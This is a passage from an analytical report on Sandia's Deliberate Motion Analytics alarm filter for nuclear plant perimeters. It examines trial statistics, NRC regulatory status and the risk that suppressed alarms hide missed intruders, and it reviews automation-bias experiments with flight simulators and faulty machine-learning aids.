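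Russell's division of the desert count into weather and wildlife also looks unreliable. Wildlife makes up 5.00% of both the radar alarms and the video alarms. Two such different sensors are unlikely to agree that closely by chance, so somebody probably applied a fixed 5% share to both totals. The alarms arrived at about 1.6 a second, too fast for anyone to identify the cause of each one. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how well DMA copes with animals.

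Most of the desert alarms also came from the video, and Russell suspected a bad camera or an unstable tower that shook in the wind. His plots show one camera producing about 100,000 alarms a day and a second producing about a million. The count averages 122,752 video alarms a day, which is close to the first camera's rate alone, so it may leave out the second. The data overwhelmed the team's analysis software, and Russell wrote that he could not yet determine the long-term nuisance alarm rate.

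A huge total of suppressed alarms therefore reflects poor sensors as much as a good filter. More useful measures are how many alarms still reach the operator each day and what share of intruders the filter lets through. Having no alarms in 28 hours is weak evidence of a low daily rate. If alarms arrive at random, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 a day at 95% confidence, compared with the NRC's goal of one per zone. One alarm in six months is far stronger evidence, because the same calculation puts the true rate below one a month. The NRC advises sites to collect a full year of data on any new system because nuisance alarm rates depend heavily on location. Of the four trials, only the one in 2015 came anywhere near that length.

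The trials at working plants gave more mixed results. At D.C. Cook, DMA did not meet the DOE's nuisance alarm requirement for wildlife, probably because animals also move with purpose. The radar was also too slow to meet the detection requirement for runners. At Waterford, DMA met both requirements wherever the radar had a clear line of sight.

The Waterford testers used a 12-inch aluminium ball to stand in for a person crawling on their belly. Russell (2025), in *Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm*, estimates that the ball reflects less radar energy than a crawler (a radar cross-section of 0.07 square metres against 0.1), which makes it harder for the radar to detect. But DMA also analyses how things move, and a ball dragged by a tester presumably moves more steadily than a crawler who keeps stopping to listen.

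Filtering can also improve detection. In 95 drone flights that Russell reported in 2026, the team combined each of three radars with a passive radio receiver. The best radar detected 80% of flights alone and 88% with the receiver, and the weakest rose from 23% to 42%. The noisiest radar went from 509 nuisance alarms a day to 4. These gains came from adding a second sensor, which provided information that a filter would not have if it only sorted alarms from existing sensors.

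### What 35 detections in 35 trials show

In the desert trial, testers crossed the zone 35 times in each of four ways: walking, running, crawling on hands and knees, and crawling on their bellies. DMA detected all 140 crossings. For each way of crossing, Russell reports a 92% probability of detection at 95% confidence.

The 92% is a lower limit at 95% confidence. If the true detection probability were 0.918, the system would still detect all 35 crossings in 5% of such tests (0.918³⁵ = 0.05). The result therefore cannot rule out a system that misses one intruder in twelve. To show 99% at the same confidence, the testers would need 299 crossings without a miss, and to show 99.9%, 2,995. Pooling all 140 crossings raises the lower limit to about 98%, but only if DMA detects a belly crawler as easily as a walker.

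These figures cover the sensors and the filter together, which is what matters to a site. They apply to intruders who cross as the testers did, at evenly spaced points along a 100-metre stretch. Sandia later ran 576 tests on a simulated small reactor site, 408 of them straight across, 120 at corners and 48 on a diagonal, and Russell reports that the results exceeded the DOE's requirements. The NRC tells plants to presume that adversaries are "determined and knowledgeable". Such adversaries would know that DMA looks for deliberate motion, and might not cross in any of these ways.

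### The regulatory position in 2026

Horowitz (2026) concludes in *Topical Report for DMA* that a commercial plant could use DMA for both detection and assessment if it tested the system's performance and obtained several exemptions (permission to depart from a rule) or alternatives (other ways of satisfying one). Most of these would be needed because Sandia hopes to remove fences. Current rules require a clear isolation zone on both sides of the barrier, and a plant without that zone would need an exemption.

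The NRC's 100-metre segments also fit DMA poorly, because DMA monitors every direction at once. Horowitz thinks this difference is very likely to affect whether the NRC accepts DMA. He also points out that an attacker might disable a sensor with a single act, and guards would then struggle to tell where the attack was coming from.

Assessment is the harder step for human judgement. The NRC's guide describes two acceptable methods, fixed cameras at right angles to the intruder's expected path and guards at fixed posts. According to Russell's 2025 plan, DMA instead turns a movable camera towards the place where it has raised an alarm. The operator sees what DMA has picked out, but nothing prompts the camera to turn towards anything DMA has dropped. Unless the site keeps other cameras, the operator cannot tell from the video that the filter has missed something.

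The guide is still the October 1997 version. In its 2020 review, the NRC planned to publish a revision for comment by the end of 2021, but it did not publish the draft until February 2023. Horowitz still called Revision 4 "forthcoming" in April 2026, and NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*, a list of guides last updated on 8 September 2026, includes no newer version. The draft would let plants propose other kinds of detection system once the plant and a qualified independent agent, such as a national laboratory, have tested them. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it also helped develop DMA and holds a patent on the method, so the NRC would have to decide whether Sandia's tests count as independent.

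Sandia briefed the NRC on the test results in July 2024, and the NRC then asked for a vulnerability assessment, in which people who understand the sensors and the algorithm try to cross undetected. Russell planned the multi-agency tests for March or April 2026 at Sandia's test field and listed the NRC's specialists as the only essential guests. His slides from late April 2026 still listed the assessment as in progress, with completion due in June. As of early October, no outcome appears to be public, and perhaps none will be, because the plan called for a restricted report with a secret appendix for any weaknesses.

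The assessment also leaves out cyberattacks, because DMA was still a Python prototype that the team intended to rewrite in a sturdier language. The rewritten software will need its own tests, because the published results come from the prototype. The plan left open how Management Sciences would fix a classified weakness, since its programmers have no security clearances. Sandia expects to finish commercialising DMA in September 2028.

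### Misses that leave no record

When DMA passes an alarm, the operator looks at the picture and records a cause. If the cause is a deer, the operator logs a nuisance alarm, which an engineer can count as a filter error. Nobody checks the alarms that DMA suppresses or records their causes, so the log includes nuisance alarms that DMA wrongly passed but omits any real alarms that it wrongly suppressed.

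The 2022 slides by Russell and colleagues plot every raw radar alarm over about 15 hours, a dense band of dots. DMA passed two alarms, and the team verified that both were people crossing the zone. This is a good but limited result, because the team checked only the alarms DMA had passed. If a third person had crossed and DMA had classed the track as weather, the plot would look the same apart from a few extra dots in the band.

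Sandia's definition of a nuisance alarm makes the gap harder to see. The 2025 plan counts any alarm not caused by an intruder as a nuisance, while the NRC's definition requires that someone has identified the cause. Sandia's definition is reasonable at a test field where the staff know that nobody is trespassing, but it becomes circular at a working plant, where the main reason to call a suppressed alarm a nuisance is that the filter suppressed it.

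The lopsided record also affects how engineers adjust the filter. If guards complain about deer, an engineer can make the software require more evidence before it raises an alarm, and the next month's log will show fewer deer. The log won't show a rise in missed intruders, even if the software is missing more of them. Software that learns from operators' verdicts has the same problem, because operators judge only the alarms it passes. Each adjustment looks like an improvement, so the filter may suppress more and more alarms over time.

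### What an audit can establish

Someone could check a random sample of the suppressed alarms, but hours of checking each day could still leave dozens of threats undetected. Suppose a site suppresses 5,000 alarms a day, as many as the sensors raised on Sandia's rainy day, and a reviewer checks 300 of them and finds no threat. At 45 seconds each, that takes nearly four hours. If 1% of the suppressed alarms were threats, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The reviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that threats make up less than about 1% of the suppressed alarms, or about 50 a day.

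The audit adds little to what people already assumed, because nobody believed that a nuclear plant was missing 50 intruder alarms a day. To show that the filter suppresses fewer than one intruder alarm a year, the reviewer would have to check about 5.5 million suppressed alarms without finding a threat. The filter takes three years to suppress that many, and checking them would take one person about 34 years of full-time work.

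The main problem is that a plant almost never has an intruder, and a larger sample would not solve it. A filter that suppressed every alarm would also pass the audit if nobody had tried to get in. The audit measures how many of the suppressed alarms were threats, but the site needs to know what share of intruders the filter would let through. To measure that, somebody has to act as an intruder. Staff do this on a small scale in routine perimeter tests, crossing in known ways.

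Audits might still reveal that the filter is dropping authorised workers at one corner of the site, or everything from one camera. Either would point to a fault that could hide an intruder. Reviewers would learn more from whole tracks, especially those that nearly raised an alarm, than from random dots. But they would need to be better than the filter at spotting intruders, even after hours of pictures that contain none.

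### False assurance

False assurance is confidence in a site's security that comes from seeing few alarms, when the filter might be hiding threats. Operators can have this confidence about the current shift, and managers can have it about the whole system.

Operators make a mistake if they treat a quiet console as proof that the perimeter is clear. Suppose the sensors detect 95% of intruders. An unfiltered console then stays silent for the other 5%. If a filter passes only 90% of the intruders that the sensors detect, the console stays silent for 14.5% of all intruders (1 − 0.95 × 0.9), nearly three times as many. Silence still suggests that nobody is there, but the filter has made it the console's normal state, so the operator sees more of it and has less reason to trust it.

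Managers mostly see totals, so a drop from thousands of nuisance alarms to one looks to them like better security. It also saves money. Blemel's list of savings from DMA includes fewer fences, cameras and responders, and response forces that serve several reactors from a distance. Sandia estimates that a DMA perimeter for a small reactor would cost 40% less than a traditional one, partly because it needs no inner fence and no lights for detection.

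Each saving may be sensible if DMA performs as it did in the tests. But a second set of sensors or a guard on patrol might notice an intruder DMA had missed, and managers would have few other ways to learn of the miss. A filter's record on nuisance alarms could reassure managers, as the favourable review did at Y-12, even though it doesn't measure misses.

### The filter in the detection formula

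The formula for the probability of detection in the first section multiplies P<sub>S</sub>, the sensor's share, by P<sub>A</sub>, the operator's. A filter adds a third factor, P<sub>F</sub>, the share of sensed intruders that it passes:

P<sub>D</sub> = P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>F</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>

A filter's P<sub>F</sub> can only lower the product, so the filter has to make up the loss by raising P<sub>A</sub>, as it might if an operator with fewer alarms looked at each one more carefully. The table compares two sites that install the same filter. Without it, the operator at one site is overloaded and recognises 60% of intruders, while the operator at the other recognises 90%. The figures are illustrative and assume that both operators reach 95% with the filter.

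| | Sensor | Filter | Operator | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded operator, no filter | 0.95 | none | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Overloaded operator, with filter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Good operator, no filter | 0.95 | none | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Good operator, with filter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The same filter greatly helps the first site and slightly harms the second. The break-even value of P<sub>F</sub> is the operator's accuracy without the filter divided by the accuracy with it. At the first site that is 0.60 ÷ 0.95, so the filter must pass at least 63% of sensed intruders. At the second it is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 95%. To judge whether a filter is worth having, a site therefore needs to know how accurate its operators are now, which it cannot learn from a vendor's figures.

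To break even at the second site, the sensor and filter together must catch 90% of intruders (0.95 × 0.947), and Sandia's desert trial gave a lower limit of 92% for each kind of crossing. DMA would probably be worth having at either site against intruders who behave like Sandia's testers, provided that the operators do reach 95%.

That assumption about the operators matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Part of any apparent gain in their accuracy can come from the filter removing intruders they would have missed anyway. Suppose the sensors pick up 100 intruders, 90 plain and 10 faint. Without a filter, an operator recognises 60 of the plain ones and none of the faint ones, so his accuracy is 60%. If a filter drops the 10 faint ones, he still recognises 60 of the remaining 90, and his accuracy appears to rise to 67% although he has caught no more intruders.

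An operator who sees one harmless alarm a month might also get worse, coming to expect nothing from the console and recognising only half of the intruders who appear on it. Detection at the first site would then fall from 0.57 to 0.43. Even a filter that passed every intruder would raise it only to 0.48.

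## Flight simulator experiments on errors of omission

An operator whose software flags nearly every problem has less reason to look for others. Researchers have studied how people behave in this situation mostly in simulated cockpits, which have both automated aids and plain instruments that a pilot can check them against. An experimenter can make an aid fail to report a problem that the instruments show, and then count how many people notice.

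### Eighty students and a monitoring aid

*Automation*, a final report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes one such experiment, which appears to be the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, a little over an hour in all. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges. If a gauge went into its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button before it returned to normal. Over the eight flights there were 100 events, one every 40 seconds on average.

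Half the students also had an automated aid, a panel that displayed a message when an event occurred, with instructions on what to do. The panel displayed no message for six events, and for six others it displayed an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

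Of the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%, although the events and the gauges were the same. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%. (Skitka at one point puts their accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but her own average implies 59%, which is also the published figure.)

The aid still raised the total score. The table gives the average number of events each group handled correctly. The two middle rows follow from Skitka's averages by subtraction.

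| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The scoring probably favors the unaided group. Any button press counted as noticing an unannounced event, and students without an aid could not follow its wrong instructions. At face value, students with the aid handled 11 more events correctly where it worked and 6 fewer where it failed. If the aid had never given a wrong instruction, it could have failed to announce about one event in four before students would have done better without it.

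The aided students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who said that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it failed more often tended to make fewer. Skitka reverses this last result in her summary, apparently because she treats the students' estimates of how often the aid failed as estimates of its reliability.

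### Pilots, second crew members and accountability

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a similar study of professional pilots who flew aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In the simulator, the automation sometimes failed without a warning, for example by loading the wrong altitude, but the displays showed the error. The pilots missed roughly half of these failures. They also shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and some later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

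The pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But assigning accountability to some pilots at random made no significant difference, so the feeling may just be more common among careful people. In 2000, however, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. At a nuclear site, supervisors see a guard's needless calls but almost never his misses, so holding him accountable might make him slower to call.

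In another experiment in the NASA report, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. All had the aid, and they missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. Neither having a partner nor seeing the word "Verify" beside each message made a significant difference. Training that explained errors of omission and commission reduced commission errors from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but did not significantly change omissions.

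With so few crews, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Judging by the spread of the scores, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting a benefit only if a partner prevented about one omission in six events. Still, the result is a warning for nuclear plants, which rely on a secondary alarm station to back up the first. The students' partners could at least see the gauges, but neither operator sees an alarm that a filter suppresses for both stations.

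### Complacency as a matter of attention

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had already shown in 1993 that people supervise an aid less well when its reliability is constant. In their simulator people did three tasks at once: tracking a target, managing fuel, and supervising automation that detected and corrected engine malfunctions. For some, the automation caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 88% or 56%, and for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. The first group caught about a third of the malfunctions that the automation missed, and the second caught about four fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When supervising the automation was their only task, people caught nearly all of the malfunctions it missed, whether its reliability was constant or not.

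Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking an aid less than one should. Central alarm station (CAS) operators resemble the participants who did badly, since they also have other tasks, such as answering radios, controlling doors and keeping records. The reliability of a filter that suppresses alarms will also look constant to them even if it varies. The filter might miss far more intruders in fog than in clear weather, but the console would be quiet in both.

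Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people allocate attention. People with a reliable aid give less attention to the raw information, and still less with each hour that passes without a visible failure. They sometimes look at a reading that contradicts the aid without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both novices and experts, and thought that practice alone would not remove it.

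Skitka also tested whether people who follow bad advice have ignored the other evidence or have seen it and discounted it. She asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft in trouble, with the flight computer reporting a fire in one engine and the gauges showing that the other was failing. Across 18 versions of the story, she varied how reliable each source was and how far away the nearest airport was. The students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that errors of commission usually come from a failure to check. That seems too strong, because her story gave the students both readings and told them how reliable each was, while a busy person would have to look for the second reading.

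### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is the tendency to act when the system gives a warning. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. In principle, compliance should depend on how often warnings are correct, and reliance on how often the absence of a warning is correct. Frequent false alarms should then lower only compliance, and frequent misses should lower only reliance.

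Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students, who each tracked a moving target while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went outside its safe range on 40 of the 80 scored trials. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these aids caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures.

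The students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures that it missed by watching the gauge, but their tracking suffered. Their average error was 182, against roughly 100 to 130 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid had an average tracking error of 243. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error before any alarm sounded in a trial, so these students must also have been watching the gauge during silence. False alarms had therefore reduced both compliance and reliance. The difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance, as each group had only about eight students, but the students with the false-alarm-prone aid were also significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 against 2.61).

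Skitka's aided students caught only 59% of the events their aid failed to announce, compared with 95% in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. Dixon and colleagues had told their students which kind of mistake to expect, the aid made that mistake often, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether the student had been right. An operator whose filter suppresses alarms gets no such feedback when he misses an intruder.

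Suppressing false alarms should improve compliance, because more of the remaining alarms deserve attention and the operator can check each one against the video. But when the filter misses a real event, the only protection is the operator's willingness to look without being prompted. If the results of Dixon and colleagues carry over to alarm stations, removing false alarms will reduce that willingness.

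Nuisance alarms also have a small benefit, because each one makes the operator look at part of the perimeter. At 860 alarms a day, the rough estimate for Y-12, he would look every 100 seconds on average. With DMA's one alarm in six months, he would look only when he thought to.

### Is it a bias?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed events do not prove complacency. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything at once, and if an aid rarely fails, the sensible plan is to check it rarely. An operator who follows that plan perfectly will still miss some events that occur between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have checked the aid and then show that the operator checked it less often.

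Skitka's experiment can illustrate the objection. Suppose that every event was a gauge that stayed red for ten seconds, in flights that lasted 4,000 seconds altogether. For a student without the aid, a glance at a random moment had about a 25% chance of finding a red gauge (100 × 10 ÷ 4,000). For a student with the aid, only the six unannounced events mattered, and the chance was 1.5%. A glance is worth making if

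p × C > k

where p is the chance that it catches an event, C is the cost of missing one and k is the cost of the glance. Without the aid, looking pays if a miss costs more than four glances. With the aid, a miss has to cost more than about 67. A student taking part for course credit might reasonably have decided that it didn't.

Although the aided students looked less, they tracked no better than the unaided students and reported the same effort and difficulty. If they had sensibly moved their attention to other work, some of that work should have improved. Looking less may still have given them a more restful hour that the questionnaire did not detect.

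In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey measured checking directly, using a simulated process plant in which people had to open particular readings to verify an aid's diagnosis. The researchers could compare the readings people opened with the ones they needed to open. People generally checked too little, though those who had met a faulty diagnosis in training checked more. This comparison answers Moray and Inagaki's objection better than a count of misses does, at least for aids that give a diagnosis.

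*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports mixed evidence of complacency. Its model scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation in order to calculate the best one. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

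Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, write of "apparent over-reliance" because they think the word "bias" can suggest the wrong cause, and so the wrong remedy. For example, a lecture on complacency will not give more time to an operator who rarely checks because he is too busy.

Looking is worthwhile at a nuclear site because a miss would do so much harm. Suppose that one intruder comes in a century and needs five minutes to reach the target, that the sensors and filter together miss him 14.5% of the time, as in the previous section's example, and, generously, that the operator can take in the whole site in a five-second glance. The chance that any one glance catches an intruder the system missed is then about one in 72 million. Each such catch would take about 50 working years of glances, a small effort compared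 with the harm from a theft of bomb-grade uranium. But the typical operator would retire without ever having caught anyone this way, so he would conclude from experience that the glances were a waste of time.

### Research on AI aids

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants, published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explaining an AI system's advice may make users more accepting of the system but often does not make their decisions more accurate. Both simple and technical explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Making people put more effort into verification worked better. The review left out conference papers, where much of the research on AI appears.

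They also deal mainly with AI systems that offer a prediction or recommendation for each decision. In an alarm station, a filter that labels alarms fits this description, because the operator has both a label and a clip and can be required to study the clip before accepting the label. When the filter suppresses an alarm, the operator makes no decision that could be slowed down and receives no advice that could be explained. Sandia's experiments with faulty machine learning outputs are closer to the guard's visual task.

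Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. They are concerned with the "human in the loop", the person an organisation keeps in a process to catch the machine's mistakes. When a filter suppresses alarms, the operator is in the loop only for the alarms it lets through.

### What the operator can check

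In Skitka's experiment, unaided students succeeded 97% of the time on the six test events, which shows that the gauges were easy enough to read. The aided students could therefore have avoided their extra misses by looking at the gauges. A filter that suppresses alarms, by contrast, causes some omissions because operators never see those alarms.

The gauges also made the students' unreliable aid tolerable. The aid could have missed about one event in four before the students would have been better off without it, because they still caught more than half of the events it missed. If the experimenters had hidden the gauges, the students would have caught none of those events, and by the same arithmetic the limit would have been about one event in nine.

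An alarm station operator has some substitutes for gauges. He can watch the raw video, or read the sensor logs if the site keeps them and lets him see them. The three-kilometre perimeter in the first section has 30 zones. If each has one camera and he watches each view for five seconds, a full round takes two and a half minutes. The slowest walker in Sandia's tests needs 30 seconds to cross a 30-foot strip, so the operator would have at best about a one in four chance of seeing that walker. For a runner who crosses in two seconds, the chance would be about one in twenty. These figures assume that the operator recognises everyone he sees, does nothing else during his shift, and keeps up the effort for years without finding anyone.

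The logs are no easier to use live. On a day with 5,000 sensor signals, one arrives every 17 seconds on average, and an operator who tried to follow them would have the workload that the filter was supposed to remove. A console could instead show how many alarms the filter has suppressed in each zone over the last few minutes. A sudden rise in one zone on a calm night would give the operator a reason to point a camera there, though a single intruder who set off only one or two sensors would hardly change the count.

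## Sandia's experiments with faulty machine learning outputs

A guard checking an alarm searches a picture for a person, which takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. Psychologists at Sandia studied how well people do this when software has already marked the picture, sometimes wrongly. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 1,400 online participants. The researchers simulated the software's output instead of using a real model so they could control how often and in what way it was wrong.

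### Looking for a T

Each image showed ten small grey letters on a cloudy grey background. Most were L-like shapes with an off-centre crossbar. The target was a T with its crossbar exactly in the middle, and 72 of the 120 images contained one. Participants clicked "Target Present" or "Target Absent", usually within a few seconds, and never found out whether they were right.

In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the letter that the software supposedly took for a T, and no box meant that it had found none. The software could make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm, in the experimental sense, was a box around an L in an image with no T. A miss was an image with a T but no box. A miscue, as airport researchers call it, was a box around an L when the real T was elsewhere in the image. Participants were told in the instructions that the boxes might not always be accurate.

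Matzen and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them $2 each. In Experiment 1, which had no boxes, 21 of the 58 participants clicked more or less at random. The researchers therefore excluded anyone who scored below 60% or failed three of the ten attention checks, and kept this rule throughout the study. The remaining 37 people judged 80% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts.

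### More accurate boxes

Experiment 2 divided 208 people into six groups. The boxes were right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. The three kinds of mistake were equally common. All participants were "masters", a status the website gives its most reliable workers.

The table compares their scores with what someone would score by answering "present" whenever there was a box, without looking at the letters. These hypothetical scores are calculated from the experiment's design. They count miscues as correct, because a person who trusts a misplaced box still gives the right answer.

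| Images on which the boxes were right | Score from copying the boxes | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

Participants scored higher when the boxes were more accurate, and even boxes that were wrong half the time seem to have helped, since people without boxes scored 80%. But participants contributed less as the boxes improved. Some of that decline was unavoidable, because more accurate boxes leave fewer mistakes to correct, but participants also corrected a smaller share of the mistakes. At 50% accuracy they recovered about 60% of the points they would have lost by copying the boxes, and at 90% accuracy about 40%. At 95% accuracy they scored no better than they would have by copying the boxes.

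Matzen and colleagues also separately scored the images that the software got wrong. When the boxes were 70% accurate, people correctly rejected 94% of the false alarms but found only 66% of the Ts that the software had missed. At 90% accuracy, the figures were 89% and 52%. People can reject a false alarm by checking one letter, but to find a missed T they must search the whole image, and without a box they have no cue to do so. The masters found fewer of these unmarked Ts than the ordinary workers in Experiment 1, who had no help from software.

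People made these errors even when they did not overrate the software. When asked afterwards how often the boxes had been right, 98 of the 208 participants guessed too low and 42 guessed too high. Skitka's students had also underrated their aid and still failed to check it. But in the group whose boxes were right half the time, participants who overestimated the boxes' accuracy were right on 67% of the faulty images, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The difference may be because people who notice more mistakes also form a better estimate.

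### Does a better aid hide its own mistakes?

Matzen and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to overlook an aid's mistakes when it is highly accurate. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that misses are hard to find. In Experiment 2, people accepted significantly more false alarms from the 95% accurate boxes than from the 50% accurate ones. But each participant in the 95% group saw only two false alarms, so one careless click changed that participant's error rate on false alarms by 50 percentage points.

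Experiment 3 used more people, 587, mostly without the master qualification, and varied the mix of mistakes. In some groups all the faulty boxes were of one kind. People caught 78% of the false alarms when the boxes were 70% accurate, 74% at 80% and 64% at 90%. They caught 48%, 43% and 37% of the misses. Both rates fell as accuracy rose, but the effect of accuracy was not statistically significant. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues had treated this as a replication in an earlier paper for an International Atomic Energy Agency conference, *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, writing that people's ability to recognise faulty outputs had fallen as accuracy rose in both experiments.

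Groups that saw a mixture of false alarms and misses gave conflicting results. When most of the mistakes were misses, people found 46% of the missed Ts with boxes that were 70% accurate and 26% with boxes that were 90% accurate, as the theory predicts. When most were false alarms, people caught 58% of them at 70% accuracy and 89% at 90%, the opposite of the prediction. In a few comparisons in Experiments 4 and 5, people also accepted fewer false alarms from the more accurate boxes.

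The averages in these later experiments also hide a split between participants. In one group of Experiment 4, people caught 41% of the false alarms, with a standard deviation of 48 points. The standard deviation would have been about 49 if everyone had caught either all or none, so nearly everyone either consistently looked inside the boxes or consistently didn't. In Experiment 3, five people in the group whose boxes were 70% accurate and made only false-alarm errors accepted all or nearly all of the false alarms, as did 11 in the matching 90% group. People who accepted a false alarm also answered faster than those who rejected it.

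The exclusion rule made this split worse. Anyone who copied the boxes in Experiments 3 to 5 would have scored at least 70%, so the 60% threshold could not remove them, but it did remove people who made no effort when there were no boxes. It is therefore unfair to compare the 74% of Ts found in Experiment 1 with the 20% to 50% of unmarked Ts found in the later experiments, because some of the gap comes from people who were never going to look. Experiment 2 had better workers and gives a fairer comparison, which shows a smaller loss.

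Experiment 3 also suggests that visible mistakes keep people alert. When the model was 90% accurate, people caught 89% of its false alarms if these made up two thirds of its mistakes, and 50% if they made up one third. People also seemed to find more of the Ts the model missed in the first case (44% against 26%), but that difference could be due to chance. An operator whose filter suppresses alarms sees few of its mistakes.

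### Telling people to be careful

Experiment 4 tested whether people check better if they know which images matter most. The final instruction told each of the 303 participants that it was most important to get all the images right, or those with a T, or those without one. Experiment 5 gave 300 other people the same three priorities and also warned them to look out for any mistakes by the software, for its misses, or for its false alarms. The table gives the share of Ts missed by the software that people found at each level of accuracy.

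| Final instruction | 70% accurate | 80% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images matter | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T matter most | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Look out for any mistake | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Images with a T matter most; look out for misses | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Images without a T matter most; look out for false alarms | 19% | 31% | 38% |

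Warning people about misses or false alarms did not help them catch the type of error they were warned about. The only instruction that clearly improved the search for missed Ts did not mention errors. People who were told that the images without a T mattered most found significantly more missed Ts than those who were told that all images mattered. They also spent longer on images without a box. Matzen and colleagues think these participants searched those images to confirm that no T was there. The gain disappeared when the researchers added a warning about false alarms to this instruction, presumably because participants turned their attention back to the boxes.

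The general warning helped somewhat. Averaged over the three levels of accuracy, people who read it found 37% of the missed Ts, against 26% for those who were simply told to get everything right, and they caught 59% of the false alarms, against 43%. Matzen and colleagues say at one point that warnings did not improve performance on misses, but their own comparison of the two experiments shows a significant improvement from the general warning. Even with that warning, people overlooked most of the missed Ts.

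Studies of other tasks also find that warnings have limited effects. Matzen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Melina Kunar and Derrick Watson on simulated breast screening. Warning participants that the aid could lead them to miss a cancer changed little, but telling them not to use the aid's marks at all improved their results where the marks were wrong.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found more benefit from telling people that an AI can be wrong. Their participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, with advice from a simulated AI whose errors all went in the same direction. Participants followed the wrong advice less often after reading that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, but people who had the warning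 and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Whether the AI wrongly called a sample diseased or wrongly called it healthy made no significant difference in their experiments, but the kind of mistake mattered a great deal in Sandia's. This is probably because people can judge a sample's main colour at a glance, whatever the AI advises, but have to search for a T that it missed. If so, alarm station operators will easily correct a wrong label when a person fills the frame, but will struggle to when he is a few pixels at the edge of a 100-metre zone.

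A site that uses a labelling filter could try Sandia's more successful wording by asking the operator to confirm that the zone is empty before he closes a clip labelled "rain", instead of reminding him that the filter sometimes misses intruders. Nobody appears to have tried this with guards. The benefit might also fade over months of empty clips, whereas Sandia's participants had to remember the instruction for only 120 images.

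### Airport screeners and the wrong red frame

Online workers earning $2 have little reason to search hard, which Matzen and colleagues call a major limitation. For *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 112 professional cabin baggage screeners at an international airport (the paper's highlights give 115) and analysed the results of 99. The screeners took part during paid working hours and judged 534 realistic X-ray images of bags, with 15 seconds for each.

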